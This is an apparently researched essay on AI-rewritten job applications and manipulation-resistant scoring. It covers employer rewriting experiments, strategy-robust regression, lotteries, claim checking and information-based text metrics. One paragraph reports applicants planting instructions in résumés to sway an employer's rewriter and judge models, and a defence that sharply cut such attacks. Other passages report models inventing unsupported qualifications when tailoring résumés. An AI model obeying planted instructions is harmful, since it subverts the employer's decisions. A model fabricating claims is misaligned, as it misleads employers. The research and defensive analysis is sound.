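Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 real résumés from the technology sector, half from designers and half from project managers. They scored the résumés against two real advertisements, one for a user-experience (UX) designer at Google and one for a product manager at DoorDash. The scores came from Resume Matcher, an open-source program that compares the words in a résumé with those in an advertisement. Applicants counted as qualified for a job simply if they came from the matching half of the sample. A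 random half of the applicants could use GPT-4o, as could the employer, while the others had a weaker model or none.

Each cell shows the result without and then with the employer's rewriting:

| Job | Unprivileged group's model | Qualified applicants accepted | Gap between groups (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UX designer | none | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 | 63.3% → 68.9% |
| UX designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 | 62.9% → 65.0% |
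| UX designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% → 36% | 0 → −1 | 66.2% → 67.7% |
| Product manager | none | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 | 54.8% → 56.3% |
| Product manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 | 54.3% → 55.1% |
| Product manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 | 55.4% → 56.1% |

The first row contains the main result, but its numbers are slightly inconsistent. Half of the résumés were qualified, so an employer that accepted only 22% of those could be right about at most 61% of applicants, yet the reported accuracy is 63.3%. The numbers would be consistent if the 22 and the 27 had been swapped by mistake. The share of qualified applicants accepted would then have risen from 27% to 38%, and the gap would have fallen from 22 points to 1. Either way, nearly all of the gain went to qualified applicants who had no model.

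The product-manager results are much weaker. With or without the scheme, the employer did little better than the 50% accuracy it would have achieved by rejecting everyone. One likely reason is that the "qualified" applicants were project managers, not product managers. In an earlier test with the same advertisement, designers' résumés rewritten by GPT-4o scored about as well as project managers' originals.

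The cut-off also moved, rising from 84.3 to 86.1 in a separate check on the product-manager job. Cohen and colleagues call this 1.8-point difference slight, but rewriting added only 2.4 points to the score of the one résumé they print in full. They suggest the cut-off rose because some of the highest-scoring designers happened to be in the group without a model, so the employer's rewriting raised the scores that determined it. When they reassigned the groups at random in each trial, the cut-off rose by only about half a point.

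There was little or no gap to close when the unprivileged group had GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offered free at the time. This suggests that unequal access matters most when some people use a reasonably good chatbot and others use none. A free model can still put applicants at a disadvantage if it is weak enough. In comparisons made with the CV in view, letters by the two models that Pagan and colleagues ran locally won 36% and 42% of the time against other models' letters, while letters by the best models won 56%. Pagan and colleagues treat such local models as the only option for applicants who can't pay, although those applicants could also use a free chatbot online.

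All the models in Cohen and colleagues' experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Several 2026 studies test the scheme's assumptions, but not the scheme itself.

### When rewriting invents facts

The theory works only if rewriting an application leaves its facts unchanged, but Cohen and colleagues found that rewriting can change them. When they gave GPT-4o a designer's résumé and an advertisement for a project manager, the rewritten résumé included the claim that the designer had "managed the full project life cycle", a phrase close to the advertisement's. For the main experiment, they therefore left the advertisement out of the prompt and told the model that the applicant would be punished for lying. They found no invented facts in the sample of results they checked.

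Instructions like these help, but they may not be enough when the model sees the advertisement. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 tailor ten made-up résumés to job advertisements. About 97% of the tailored résumés contained at least one unsupported claim, and the average was nearly seven per résumé. Strict instructions to add nothing cut these figures to 50% and about one. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, still added unsupported claims to 90% of résumés without such instructions. Some of these changes were small, such as leaving out the word "basic" before a skill.

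Each advertisement asked for something the applicant lacked. In 47% of one set of rewrites made without the strict instructions, the new résumé implied that the applicant had it. With the instructions, this fell to 5%. These mistakes are more serious for an employer because they help the applicants who don't meet the requirements.

*Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) found fewer errors, but its software checked only for certain kinds. Without safeguards, the software detected an average of 2.5 errors per résumé from GPT-4.1-nano and 5.4 from GPT-4o-mini. Most involved cloud-computing services, such as adding experience with Microsoft's cloud to the résumé of someone who had used only Amazon's. Instructing GPT-4.1-nano to stick to the facts eliminated all detected errors at its least random setting. Both studies used small sets of synthetic résumés and job advertisements designed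 to elicit errors, so real error rates could be lower.

A model can also score higher because it invents more, in which case choosing the highest-scoring model makes the problem worse. An employer could keep the advertisement out of the prompt, as Cohen and colleagues did, and give recruiters only the shortlisted applicants' original résumés. An invented qualification might still get someone onto the shortlist, but the recruiter wouldn't see it.

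### When the scorer is a language model

Resume Matcher compares words, and a language-model judge may respond to rewriting quite differently. Chen and Xiao ran two word-matching programs on the same résumés as their language-model judges. Changing the presentation altered the word matchers' verdicts on 4% to 5% of pairs and the language models' verdicts on 28% to 46%. Chen and Xiao warn that this comparison overstates the word matchers' stability, because the rewritten résumés kept many of the job's key phrases. The word matchers also put the better candidate first in fewer than half of pairs.

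With a language-model judge, the employer's rewriting has more differences in style to even out, but it also makes the scores depend more on luck. An erratic judge will sometimes give the second version a high score for no good reason, and the scheme keeps the higher of the two scores. This helps unqualified applicants too, so an employer that wants to keep all of them out would have to raise the cut-off.

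The judge's preference for its own writing might even be useful here. If the model that Xu and colleagues found to favour its own summaries rewrote every résumé, every applicant would have a version in the style it prefers. But making the style uniform doesn't always remove self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had judges choose between their own answers to reading-comprehension questions and another model's. When two words in the judge's own wrong answer were replaced with synonyms, the judge became less likely to prefer that answer. When the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, it became more likely to prefer its own wrong answer, apparently because it then chose the answer it agreed with. This may matter less for résumés, since the judge has no answer of its own about an applicant's work history.

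### Applicants who plan for the rewrite

The scheme gives applicants less reason to pay for a better model, because the employer will rewrite their résumés anyway. But applicants who can test their drafts may still gain by writing many and submitting the best. Suppose each draft independently has a 20% chance of passing. A privileged applicant who writes 20 drafts has a 99% chance that at least one passes. Suppose also that an unprivileged applicant with no model has no chance without the employer's rewrite and a 20% chance with it. The theorem still holds, but the rewrite narrows the gap only from 99 points to 79.

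Applicants can also put instructions for the employer's models in their applications, and this scheme gives them two models to target, the rewriter and the judge. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that clearly separating a résumé's text from the employer's instructions and adding explicit rules about who may change a decision cut the success rate of such attacks from about 96% to below 6%.

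False claims are harder to deal with. If the employer's rewriting evens out style, applicants who want an advantage have more reason to misstate the facts. A rewriter that works as intended preserves the claims it receives, so a certificate that the bookkeeper never earned would appear in both versions.

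## Scoring rules that resist manipulation

An employer could choose a scoring rule that still works when applicants try to game it, instead of rewriting their applications. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several such rules, under names such as "manipulation-proof" and "strategy-robust", but these names don't always mean the same thing.

### Three meanings of "manipulation-proof"

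A scoring rule is manipulation-proof in the literal sense if applicants never gain from altering their applications and therefore don't alter them. A lottery that ignores the applications meets this standard, so a rule can meet it without helping the employer hire well.

A scoring rule can also resist manipulation in the sense that it selects the right people, whatever they do to their applications. In the worked example with k = 5, the cut-off of 0.7 selects the right people, although a fifth of all applicants rewrite their text to reach it.

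In the weakest sense, a scoring rule resists manipulation if no other rule of the same kind would do better once all applicants have responded. Such a rule can still make many mistakes. For example, when half of applicants have a reach of 0.1 and the other half 0.3, the best cut-off misclassifies 10% of applicants.

The Kenyan phone experiment tested a rule designed to predict well after participants had changed their habits in response to it. Participants did keep changing their habits under the rule, so the paper's later title, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), fits better than its original one, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

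### Why some applicants must get the same score

Suppose that two applicants can produce exactly the same texts for free, that the evaluator sees only the text, and that both applicants want the highest score they can get. Let M(a) be the set of texts that applicant a can submit and f(t) the score of text t. Applicant a then ends up with

the maximum of f(t) over all t in M(a).

If M(a) and M(b) are the same set, a and b get the same score, whatever f is. It could be a formula, a prompted language model or a panel of experts, and it could return a chance of acceptance instead of a verdict. A more intelligent judge would still give a and b the same score, because the argument doesn't depend on the judge making mistakes.

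If one applicant can submit everything another can, and more, the first does at least as well as the second. So unless somebody checks, an applicant who is willing to invent facts never scores below an otherwise identical applicant who is not.

The argument weakens only gradually as the cost of rewriting rises from zero. Suppose any given text costs the worse applicant at most 2% of the job's value more than it costs the better one. The worse applicant can always submit the same text as the better one, so under any rule the better applicant ends up ahead by at most 2% of the job's value, after subtracting what each spent. A rule can still sort the two correctly, as the cut-off of 100.5 did at k = 0.01, but the better applicant then spends nearly the full value of the job.

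Any remedy has to make one of the argument's premises false. An evaluator can rely on things that are hard to fake, or look at something besides the text, such as a reference or an independent source to compare it with. It can also ask questions that applicants want to answer differently from one another, such as whether they prefer part-time work. Keeping the scoring rule secret is meant to undermine a further, unstated premise, that applicants can work out which text scores highest.

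### When people can make some claims but not others

Economists usually assume that anyone can claim to be anyone. This lets them use the revelation principle: if a rule produces a certain result when people exaggerate, some other rule produces the same result when people tell the truth. The second rule takes each truthful report, changes it to what the person would have claimed under the first rule, and then applies the first rule. If this always worked, an evaluator who could accept the right people could do so without anyone altering their application.

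Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, showed that the revelation principle can fail when people can make only some claims. It still holds if, whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C.

The worked example breaks this condition. With a reach of 0.2, an applicant at 0.4 can pass for one at 0.6, and an applicant at 0.6 can pass for one at 0.8, but an applicant at 0.4 can't pass for one at 0.8. The cut-off of 0.7 classifies everyone correctly only because qualified applicants exaggerate. A rule that kept everyone honest would have to accept a score of 0.5, and then the applicant at 0.49 would submit 0.5 too.

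The condition holds again if applicants can write in any style and the employer checks every fact. Applicants can then leave out true facts but can't add false ones, and anyone who can cut ten facts to eight, and then eight to five, can also cut ten to five. The employer therefore loses nothing by choosing a rule under which applicants do best by being honest. Such a rule ignores style and never lowers a score because an applicant added a true fact. An employer that marks down overqualified applicants breaks this second requirement and gives a bookkeeper with a doctorate a reason to leave it out. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies how to train classifiers for this sort of case, in which people may hide a bad test score.

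Employers check only some of the facts in an application, and checking costs money. Most proposed scoring rules therefore deal with cases where faking is possible but takes effort or money.

### Giving less weight to what is easy to fake

Björkegren and colleagues start with a rule that adds β to a person's payment for each unit of some behaviour, such as a phone call. The person would naturally make x₀ calls a week. Making x calls instead costs them ½c(x − x₀)², so the first few extra calls are easy and each further one is harder. They keep adding calls until the next one costs as much as it pays, which happens when c(x − x₀) = β. Their response is therefore

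x = x₀ + β/c.

An ordinary regression finds the weights β that best predict the outcome from people's natural behaviour, x₀. The strategy-robust method instead uses x₀ + β/c, their behaviour after they respond to the weights, so it gives more weight to behaviours with a high c, which are harder to manipulate.

The method is useful because people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. If they didn't, everyone would shift by the same amount, and subtracting a constant would correct for it. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. These differences were largest for the behaviours that were easiest to change, so those behaviours harm predictions the most.

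To estimate c, the researchers made random weekly offers, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text message sent. People responded roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula implies, but reacted less to deductions than to rewards. For each cent offered, the number of texts sent changed 49 times as much as the number of people called during working hours.

The researchers then told participants they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. The standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent, because people with high incomes tended to send fewer. With c estimated at 0.035, the formula predicts that an average participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, which implies about 3 fewer. Outgoing calls were harder to fake, and the robust rule kept most of their weight (0.542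 cents per call, down from 0.625).

The experiment repeated this for several other traits, such as intelligence and marital status. Some participants saw the rule and an earnings calculator, while others knew only which trait the app was trying to guess. Across all the traits, the typical gap between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them was:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
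|---|---|---|
| Participants can't see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants can see the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23% compared with keeping it hidden. The published robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the hidden standard rule's, or about 8% higher in the 2020 version of the paper, which covered fewer traits. The robust rule did about 11% worse when published than when hidden.

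These results are good evidence that the method works, but not that it works well enough for hiring. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage could easily be due to chance. Phone use also explained less than 3% of the differences in income between participants, so neither rule had much accuracy to lose. Under the formula, people respond in proportion to what they stand to gain, so job applicants would respond far more strongly than these participants, who stood to gain a few dollars a week.

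In simulations, the method also did better than two simpler remedies. Leaving out every easily faked behaviour sometimes threw away useful information. Retraining after each round of responses came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, but then got worse.

Few employers could run an experiment like this to find out what is easy to fake, but rough guesses may be enough. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. Even so, they calculated in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that a published income rule based on the guesses would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 for one based on measured costs and $3.88 for the standard rule. The guesses didn't help with predicting intelligence. The researchers also found that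 seeing each person only once would have given similar cost estimates on average, which matters because most people apply to a firm once.

For a résumé, the formula gives the same advice as the basic game: reward what is hard to fake. As rewriting takes less and less effort, c approaches zero, and β/c grows without bound unless the weight on style also approaches zero. A conference could likewise give more weight to code that reviewers can run than to the abstract's claims about it.

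The method needs separate features with separate weights, but a language-model judge usually gives one score to a whole text. An employer could have the model extract the facts and then score them with a fixed formula. This would keep most of the style out of the score, though wording might still affect which facts the model extracts.

An employer also shouldn't count on applicants responding as clumsily as many of the Kenyans who couldn't see the rule. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) calculates how much people's scores would rise if they followed a language model's advice on where to put their effort. In most of its settings, the gain was about as large as the gain from the theoretical best response, although the models weren't given the scoring formula.

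### Giving the text less weight than the data suggest

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that an evaluator should rely on gameable data even less than the gamed data seem to justify. Their evaluator sets a score of βx plus a constant, where x is what the applicant submits, and wants the score to match η, the applicant's natural level. The applicant submits

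x = η + mβγ,

where γ is gaming ability and m is how easy x is to manipulate in general. People game more when the weight β is higher.

Suppose that η and γ are unrelated and that each has a variance of 1. With the best choice of constant, the average squared error is then

(1 − β)² + m²β⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences, and the second is the loss from differences in gaming. An evaluator who ignores x has an error of 1. A naive evaluator who fits β to honest applications chooses a weight of 1. If m is 1, this evaluator also has an error of 1.

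A performatively stable weight is one that a regression on the gamed data would return unchanged, which here means that β + m²β³ = 1. But the weight with the lowest error satisfies β + 2m²β³ = 1, so it is always smaller:

| m | Stable weight | Error | Best weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

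At the stable weight, a slightly lower β barely worsens the fit to the current data, because the error curve is flat at its minimum. But it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the next round of data more informative.

The lower weight is hard to maintain. With m = 1, an evaluator who uses 0.59 and then runs a regression on the resulting data gets a weight of 0.74. An analyst who didn't know why the weight was low would take it for an error and raise it, and applicants would start gaming more.

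As with the stricter cut-off, a small employer gains nothing if it alone lowers the weight. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about banks, noting that a bank that underuses credit data loses out to its competitors. They think a competitive market would probably produce the stable weight, and they see the lower one as something for a government or a group of firms to bring about. A large conference is better placed to benefit, because many authors write specifically for it.

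A company that scores applicants for many employers might also be able to commit to a scoring rule. In related work by Ball, an intermediary combines several features into one score but can't control what the decision-maker does with it. Ball also finds that, under certain conditions, an evaluator who can commit should respond less to every feature than the stable rule does.

In résumé screening, underweighting could mean letting the cover letter move an applicant up or down a few places without letting it decide who gets an interview. But the table also shows why underweighting won't make free text very useful for scoring. At m = 100, the best possible rule is only slightly better than ignoring the text, and committing to it gains almost nothing.

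### Letting chance decide the close cases

Employers have to accept or reject people, so they can't give a slightly lower score to everyone who might be gaming the evaluation, but they can make the chance of acceptance rise gradually with the score. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg, who argued in 2019 that random decisions of this kind can improve accuracy and reduce what people spend on manipulation.

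In the worked example with k = 5, each 0.01 added to a score costs 5% of the job's value. Suppose the chance of acceptance is zero up to a score of 0.4, rises steadily to 100% at 0.6, and stays there. Each 0.01 then adds at most 5 percentage points to the chance, so nobody gains by rewriting. (They don't lose either, but a slightly gentler slope would settle the matter.)

Applicants between 0.4 and 0.5 get in a quarter of the time on average, and those between 0.5 and 0.6 miss out a quarter of the time. The employer misjudges 5% of applicants, and nobody puts any effort into rewriting. With a cut-off of 0.65, the employer also misjudges 5%, but applicants put a good deal of effort into rewriting.

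The lottery can even beat every cut-off on accuracy. When half of applicants have a reach of 0.1 and half 0.3, a chance that rises from zero at 0.35 to 100% at 0.65 gives nobody a reason to rewrite. It gets 7.5% of applicants wrong, compared with 10% for the best cut-off. It also does better when rewriting is easy and scores can't go above 1:

| k | Errors with the best cut-off | Errors with the lottery |
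|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 47.5% |

These lotteries are manipulation-proof, since nobody alters their application, but they don't always accept the right people. As k falls, the chance of acceptance has to rise more slowly with an applicant's score, until the employer is choosing at random.

The employer has to make the random draw itself, once for each applicant and after the deadline. A language-model judge's scores are already somewhat random, but they can't replace this draw, because an applicant who can run the same judge can test twenty drafts and submit the one that got the luckiest score. The extra drafts would not help in a proper lottery.

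In the 2020 version of their paper, Björkegren and colleagues object that randomising a rule undermines a major aim of transparency, which is to let people know how they are evaluated. This objection is weaker if the employer publishes the odds, but an applicant may still resent being rejected at random. A lottery is easier to defend among applicants whose checked qualifications are about equal, where a judge would otherwise choose by style.

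### Rewarding what makes people better at the job

An employer should want applicants to try to raise their scores if the only way to do so is to become better at the job. The rules described so far ignore this case and treat every change applicants make in response to the evaluator as waste.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan asked which kinds of effort a scoring rule can encourage. The main obstacle is that people choose whatever raises their score with the least effort. If claiming to have taken a course raises an applicant's score as much as taking it, a rule based only on the claim can't encourage the applicant to take the course.

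Miller, Milli and Hardt argue in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that an evaluator must also know what causes quality to design a rule that encourages improvement. Data about past applicants may not show this. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020), Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod propose a way to learn it for linear rules. The evaluator experiments by trying a sequence of different rules and observing how people's features and later outcomes change. A large employer could do this by varying the weight it gives to training courses, if it was willing to wait to see how its hires performed.

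*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule based only on causes of the outcome can sometimes avoid mistakes altogether. In its lending example, a higher income helps someone repay a loan, whereas education might predict repayment only because both reflect a privileged background. In that case, a borrower who gets a degree to please the bank would be no more likely to repay.

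To illustrate their argument with numbers, suppose a bookkeeper needs 100 hours of training to do the job well, or only 60 with a natural talent that the employer can't see. Applicants are willing to do up to 40 extra hours to get the job. The employer requires 100 hours and confirms them with the training provider. Everyone with at least 60 hours makes up the difference and can then do the job well, with or without the talent. Everyone with fewer than 60 gives up, and none of them could have done the job, so the employer neither hires an unqualified applicant nor loses a qualified one.

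This works because talent matters only between 60 and 100 hours, and everyone in that range is willing to train enough to reach 100. Góis and colleagues prove the general result under similar conditions. If applicants would do only 20 extra hours, the rule would reject talented, qualified people with between 60 and 80 hours. If applicants became more eager, they would train more, and the rule would still make no mistakes. A rule based on style, by contrast, becomes less accurate as applicants become more eager.

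Even the successful version makes a talented applicant with 70 hours do 30 more that they didn't need. Ignoring everything that isn't a cause can also throw away useful information. A good reference doesn't make anybody better at bookkeeping, but it is evidence that they are already good at it, and it is fairly hard to fake.

Many changes that applicants make are partly real improvements and partly cosmetic. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) study applicants who become more likely to be qualified as they raise their scores. They prove that, with a single score, the best cut-off for these applicants lies between the one for honest applicants and the one for applicants who only game the score.

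In the worked example with k = 5, those two cut-offs are 0.5 and 0.7. If half of every rise in score is a real rise in quality, the employer classifies every applicant correctly with a cut-off of 0.6. The applicant at 0.4 climbs to 0.6 and ends up with a true quality of 0.5, just enough to qualify. If the whole rise is real, the employer can leave the cut-off at 0.5, because everyone who climbs to it becomes qualified.

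Shrivastava and colleagues say that their assumption suits skills and substantial credentials better than mere signals. Nearly all of a chatbot's changes to a résumé are cosmetic, so they give an employer little reason to be lenient. In peer review, clearer writing is itself an improvement, so a conference should raise its standards less in response to AI editing than an employer should, as long as the edits make papers clearer and don't just make the work look better.

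A scoring rule that rewards the causes of good job performance, such as taking a relevant course, works only if the employer confirms them, because listing a course on a résumé does not itself improve performance.

### Using more than one test

An applicant who games a test has to start again at the next one, while an applicant who learns something keeps most of it for later tests. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) uses this difference to encourage improvement even where gaming takes less effort. In its model, a person moves up or down through levels, with harder tests and larger rewards at higher levels, and stays on the same level when a test result is unclear.

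Suppose the standard rises by one unit with each test. Learning enough to rise by one unit takes 3 points of effort, and faking one unit takes 1, so faking takes less effort on the first test. But someone who never learns anything has to fake one unit on the first test, two on the second and three on the third, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 points over n tests. Someone who learns instead spends 3n. The totals are equal after five tests, and after that learning takes less effort overall.

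This simple version leaves out forgetting. In Huang and colleagues' model, skills fade without practice, which makes honesty less attractive. They still find sequences of small steps under which a person who never games does better in the long run than one who never improves.

The result depends on gaming taking effort. If the effort needed to fake a unit were 0.01 in the example above, honesty would become the better strategy only after about 600 tests. A series of written applications would therefore do little to discourage gaming with chatbots. A work sample followed by a supervised trial week and then a probation period is more promising, because skills are much harder to fake once a colleague is watching. Peer review has no obvious equivalent, because each paper usually faces much the same kind of test as the last.

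Applicants can also change their presentation between one test and the next. European banks, for example, report one safety ratio monthly and another quarterly. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) describes how some temporarily reduce their liquid assets just before the end of the quarter to make the quarterly figure look better. Similarly, a bookkeeper might stress technical accuracy in a written test and then leadership in an interview.

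In one model, an evaluator has two requirements and would rather reject qualified applicants than accept a single unqualified one. The evaluator does best by setting tests that are stricter than the real requirements and giving them in a known, fixed order. Randomising the order makes it harder to prepare for both tests, but it also keeps out qualified people. Randomisation therefore isn't always a useful defence, even though it helped in the worked example.

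The evaluator can do better still by talking to applicants before testing them. Qiu and Shan construct two procedures that each reject every unqualified applicant but also some qualified ones. Every qualified applicant can pass at least one of the two, so the evaluator can use what applicants say about themselves to send each to a suitable procedure and accept exactly the qualified ones. Applicants can lie freely and the evaluator doesn't check what they say, but unqualified applicants gain nothing by lying because they fail either procedure. An AI interviewer could hold such conversations with everyone. But the procedures keep out unqualified applicants only because changing one's attributes takes effort or money. If rewriting took neither, anyone could pass a test that consists of submitting a text.

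### How much can an unchecked claim be worth?

An employer can choose the weight of a factual claim and the frequency of checks together.

In the earlier example, a lie secured a job worth 1 unless the employer caught it (with probability p), in which case the liar lost the job and a further amount L. Suppose instead that an honest applicant already has a chance B of getting the job, and that a false claim would raise it to B + w. Lying then pays only if

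(1 − p)w > p(B + L).

The claim can therefore safely add at most p(B + L)/(1 − p) to an applicant's chances. A finalist with a 50% chance has something to lose even if L is zero. In that case, each claim can safely add up to about 6 percentage points if the employer checks 10% of such claims, and about 21 if it checks 30%.

Early screening is much harder to protect. When 291 people apply for one job, the average applicant has a 0.3% chance. Even if the employer checks 30% of claims, a claim can add only about 0.15 percentage points to that chance before lying becomes worthwhile, unless getting caught has consequences beyond that one job. An employer who gives unchecked claims more weight than this in shortlisting encourages applicants to lie. It could instead shortlist using only what it can easily look up for everyone, such as licences, and count unchecked claims only in the final round.

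A conference needs fewer checks because L is larger for researchers. If L is ten times the value of an acceptance and an author has a 25% chance of acceptance, checking 5% of papers is enough to deter a false claim that would raise that chance by up to 54 percentage points, provided reviewers can check the claim.

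## Scoring by information shared with an independent source

Checking claims one at a time is slow, and the evaluator has to decide which ones to check. If it has a second account from somebody else, it can instead score the whole text by how much the two accounts have in common. An employer might compare what the bookkeeper wrote about the last job with a letter from the former manager. Applicants who can write the same texts can then get different scores, because the score also depends on a letter they don't control.

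### What two texts share

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let p(x, y) be the chance that an applicant's text is x and the reference is y, and let p(x) and p(y) be the chances of each on its own. If text and reference were unrelated, p(x, y) would equal p(x)p(y), and the ratio of the two, r(x, y), would always be 1. The *f*-mutual information measures how far r is from 1:

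I_f(X; Y) = the sum of p(x)p(y) f(r(x, y)) over all x and y,

where f is a convex function (its graph never bends downwards) with f(1) = 0. Setting f(r) = r log r gives ordinary, or Shannon, mutual information. Setting f(r) = ½|r − 1| gives total-variation information, which never exceeds 1.

Suppose that half of all applicants are good and half are bad, and that each text and each reference says only "good" or "bad". Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree 68% of the time, because both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%:

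| | Reference says "good" | Reference says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Text says "good" | 34% | 16% |
| Text says "bad" | 16% | 34% |

If the text and the reference were unrelated, every cell would be 25%. Each cell is 9 points away from 25%, so the total-variation information is half of 4 × 0.09, or 0.18. If every applicant has a chatbot rewrite the text to say "good", the text and the reference agree only as often as they would by chance, and the information falls to 0. If only half of the applicants with a "bad" text have it rewritten, the information falls to 0.09.

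The data-processing inequality states that this always happens. If someone turns X into X′ knowing nothing about the reference Y beyond what X reveals, then

I_f(X′; Y) ≤ I_f(X; Y).

Rewriting can preserve the information in a text or destroy it, but can't add to it.

This scoring also gives an individual applicant a reason to be honest. Suppose the employer adds a point if the text agrees with the applicant's own reference and subtracts a point if it agrees with a randomly chosen reference for somebody else. An honest text earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 points on average. An applicant who writes "good" when an honest text would say "bad" earns 0.32 − 0.5 = −0.18 on average. However, an honest "bad" scores as well as an honest "good", because the score measures how informative the text is rather than how good the applicant is.

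### From peer prediction to language models

The idea comes from peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 as a way to pay people for opinions that nobody can verify. Their scheme uses each person's report to predict another person's report on the same item, then pays the first person based on the prediction's accuracy. In the example, a report of "good" becomes a prediction that the other person has a 68% chance of saying "good". Lying makes the prediction worse, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning it is the best choice for anyone who expects the others to be honest.

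Using the scheme requires knowing how often different reports occur together, as in the table above. For multiple-choice questions, later researchers estimated these frequencies from many reports or asked people to predict one another's answers. Neither method suits free text, where hardly any two reports are the same.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, used a language model to estimate how likely one review of a paper is, given another. They first had a model restate both reviews in a standard style, so that similar phrasing wouldn't count. In a second version, the predicting model was also given the paper's abstract, so a review that only repeated the abstract earned nothing extra.

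They tested both versions on reviews of 300 papers submitted to the 2020 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the score by 2.9 points on average, but the difference had a standard deviation of 20.5. The differences were roughly normally distributed, so the human review would score higher in only about 56% of comparisons. Showing the model the abstract raises this to about 64%. That may be good enough for payments that average out over many reviews, but not for judging a single review.

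In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues turned the method into an estimate of Shannon information called GEM. It measures how much more likely the reference becomes when the model is given the text.

### Asking the model a different question

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a language model whether two texts come from the same source, without using any probabilities. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the model identifies correctly, plus the same share for different-source pairs, minus 1. In the example, a model that answers "yes" whenever two texts agree correctly identifies 68% of same-source pairs and 50% of different-source pairs, which again gives 0.18. No other way of answering gives a higher average score.

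They prefer total variation to Shannon information partly because it is easier to certify. Without assumptions about how people write, no method can reliably certify more than about 18 bits of Shannon information from 100 pairs of texts, although long texts may share far more. By the same theorem, the limit on certifiable total variation is just below its maximum possible value of 1.

In the main test, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions of each text in ten data sets of translations, summaries and paper reviews. Some versions were faithful or changed only the style, while others distorted the content or left much of it out. The same-source score separated the two kinds by more than half a standard deviation in all ten data sets. When GPT-4o-mini acted as a judge and chose the better text, it reached that separation in nine data sets with the source and in four without it. The judge that saw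 the source separated the versions better than the same-source score in two data sets. Without the source, the judge preferred the worse reviews of ICLR papers.

Robertson and Koyejo also altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways: changing the case of letters, adding tags, padding the text with rows of the letter X and inserting short codes. The same-source score still ranked a pair of faithful summaries above a mixed pair 71% to 76% of the time, down from 77% before the changes. The judge that was given the source did so 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 66% before. Few applicants would pad a résumé this way, so the next study is closer to what they do.

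*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines two requirements for a metric that scores text. A metric is statistically aligned if its scores correlate with people's ratings. It is strategically aligned if its scores fall when a text loses information and don't rise when someone rewrites the text without adding any.

They used seven data sets: three of reviews (of ICLR 2026 papers and of students' work), two of summaries and two of answers to questions. They removed information by, for example, deleting every other sentence or having a model write a review from the abstract alone. They manipulated texts by rephrasing them, adding empty sentences, or making the opinions more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. Not every change suited every data set, which left 37 tests of removing information and 30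 of manipulation.

Their best metric splits the reference into statements and has Claude Haiku 4.5 decide which ones the text being scored supports. The score is the share it supports, minus the share it supports in references about other subjects. A review that supports six of ten statements from another review of the same paper, and one in ten from reviews of other papers, scores 0.5. Vague praise that fits every paper raises both shares, so it adds little to the score.

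| Method | Average correlation with human ratings | Score didn't fall when information was removed (of 37) | Score rose after manipulation (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Same-source question | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
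| Statement by statement | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |

(The correlations are averages over the four data sets with numerical ratings. The last two columns count statistically significant changes.)

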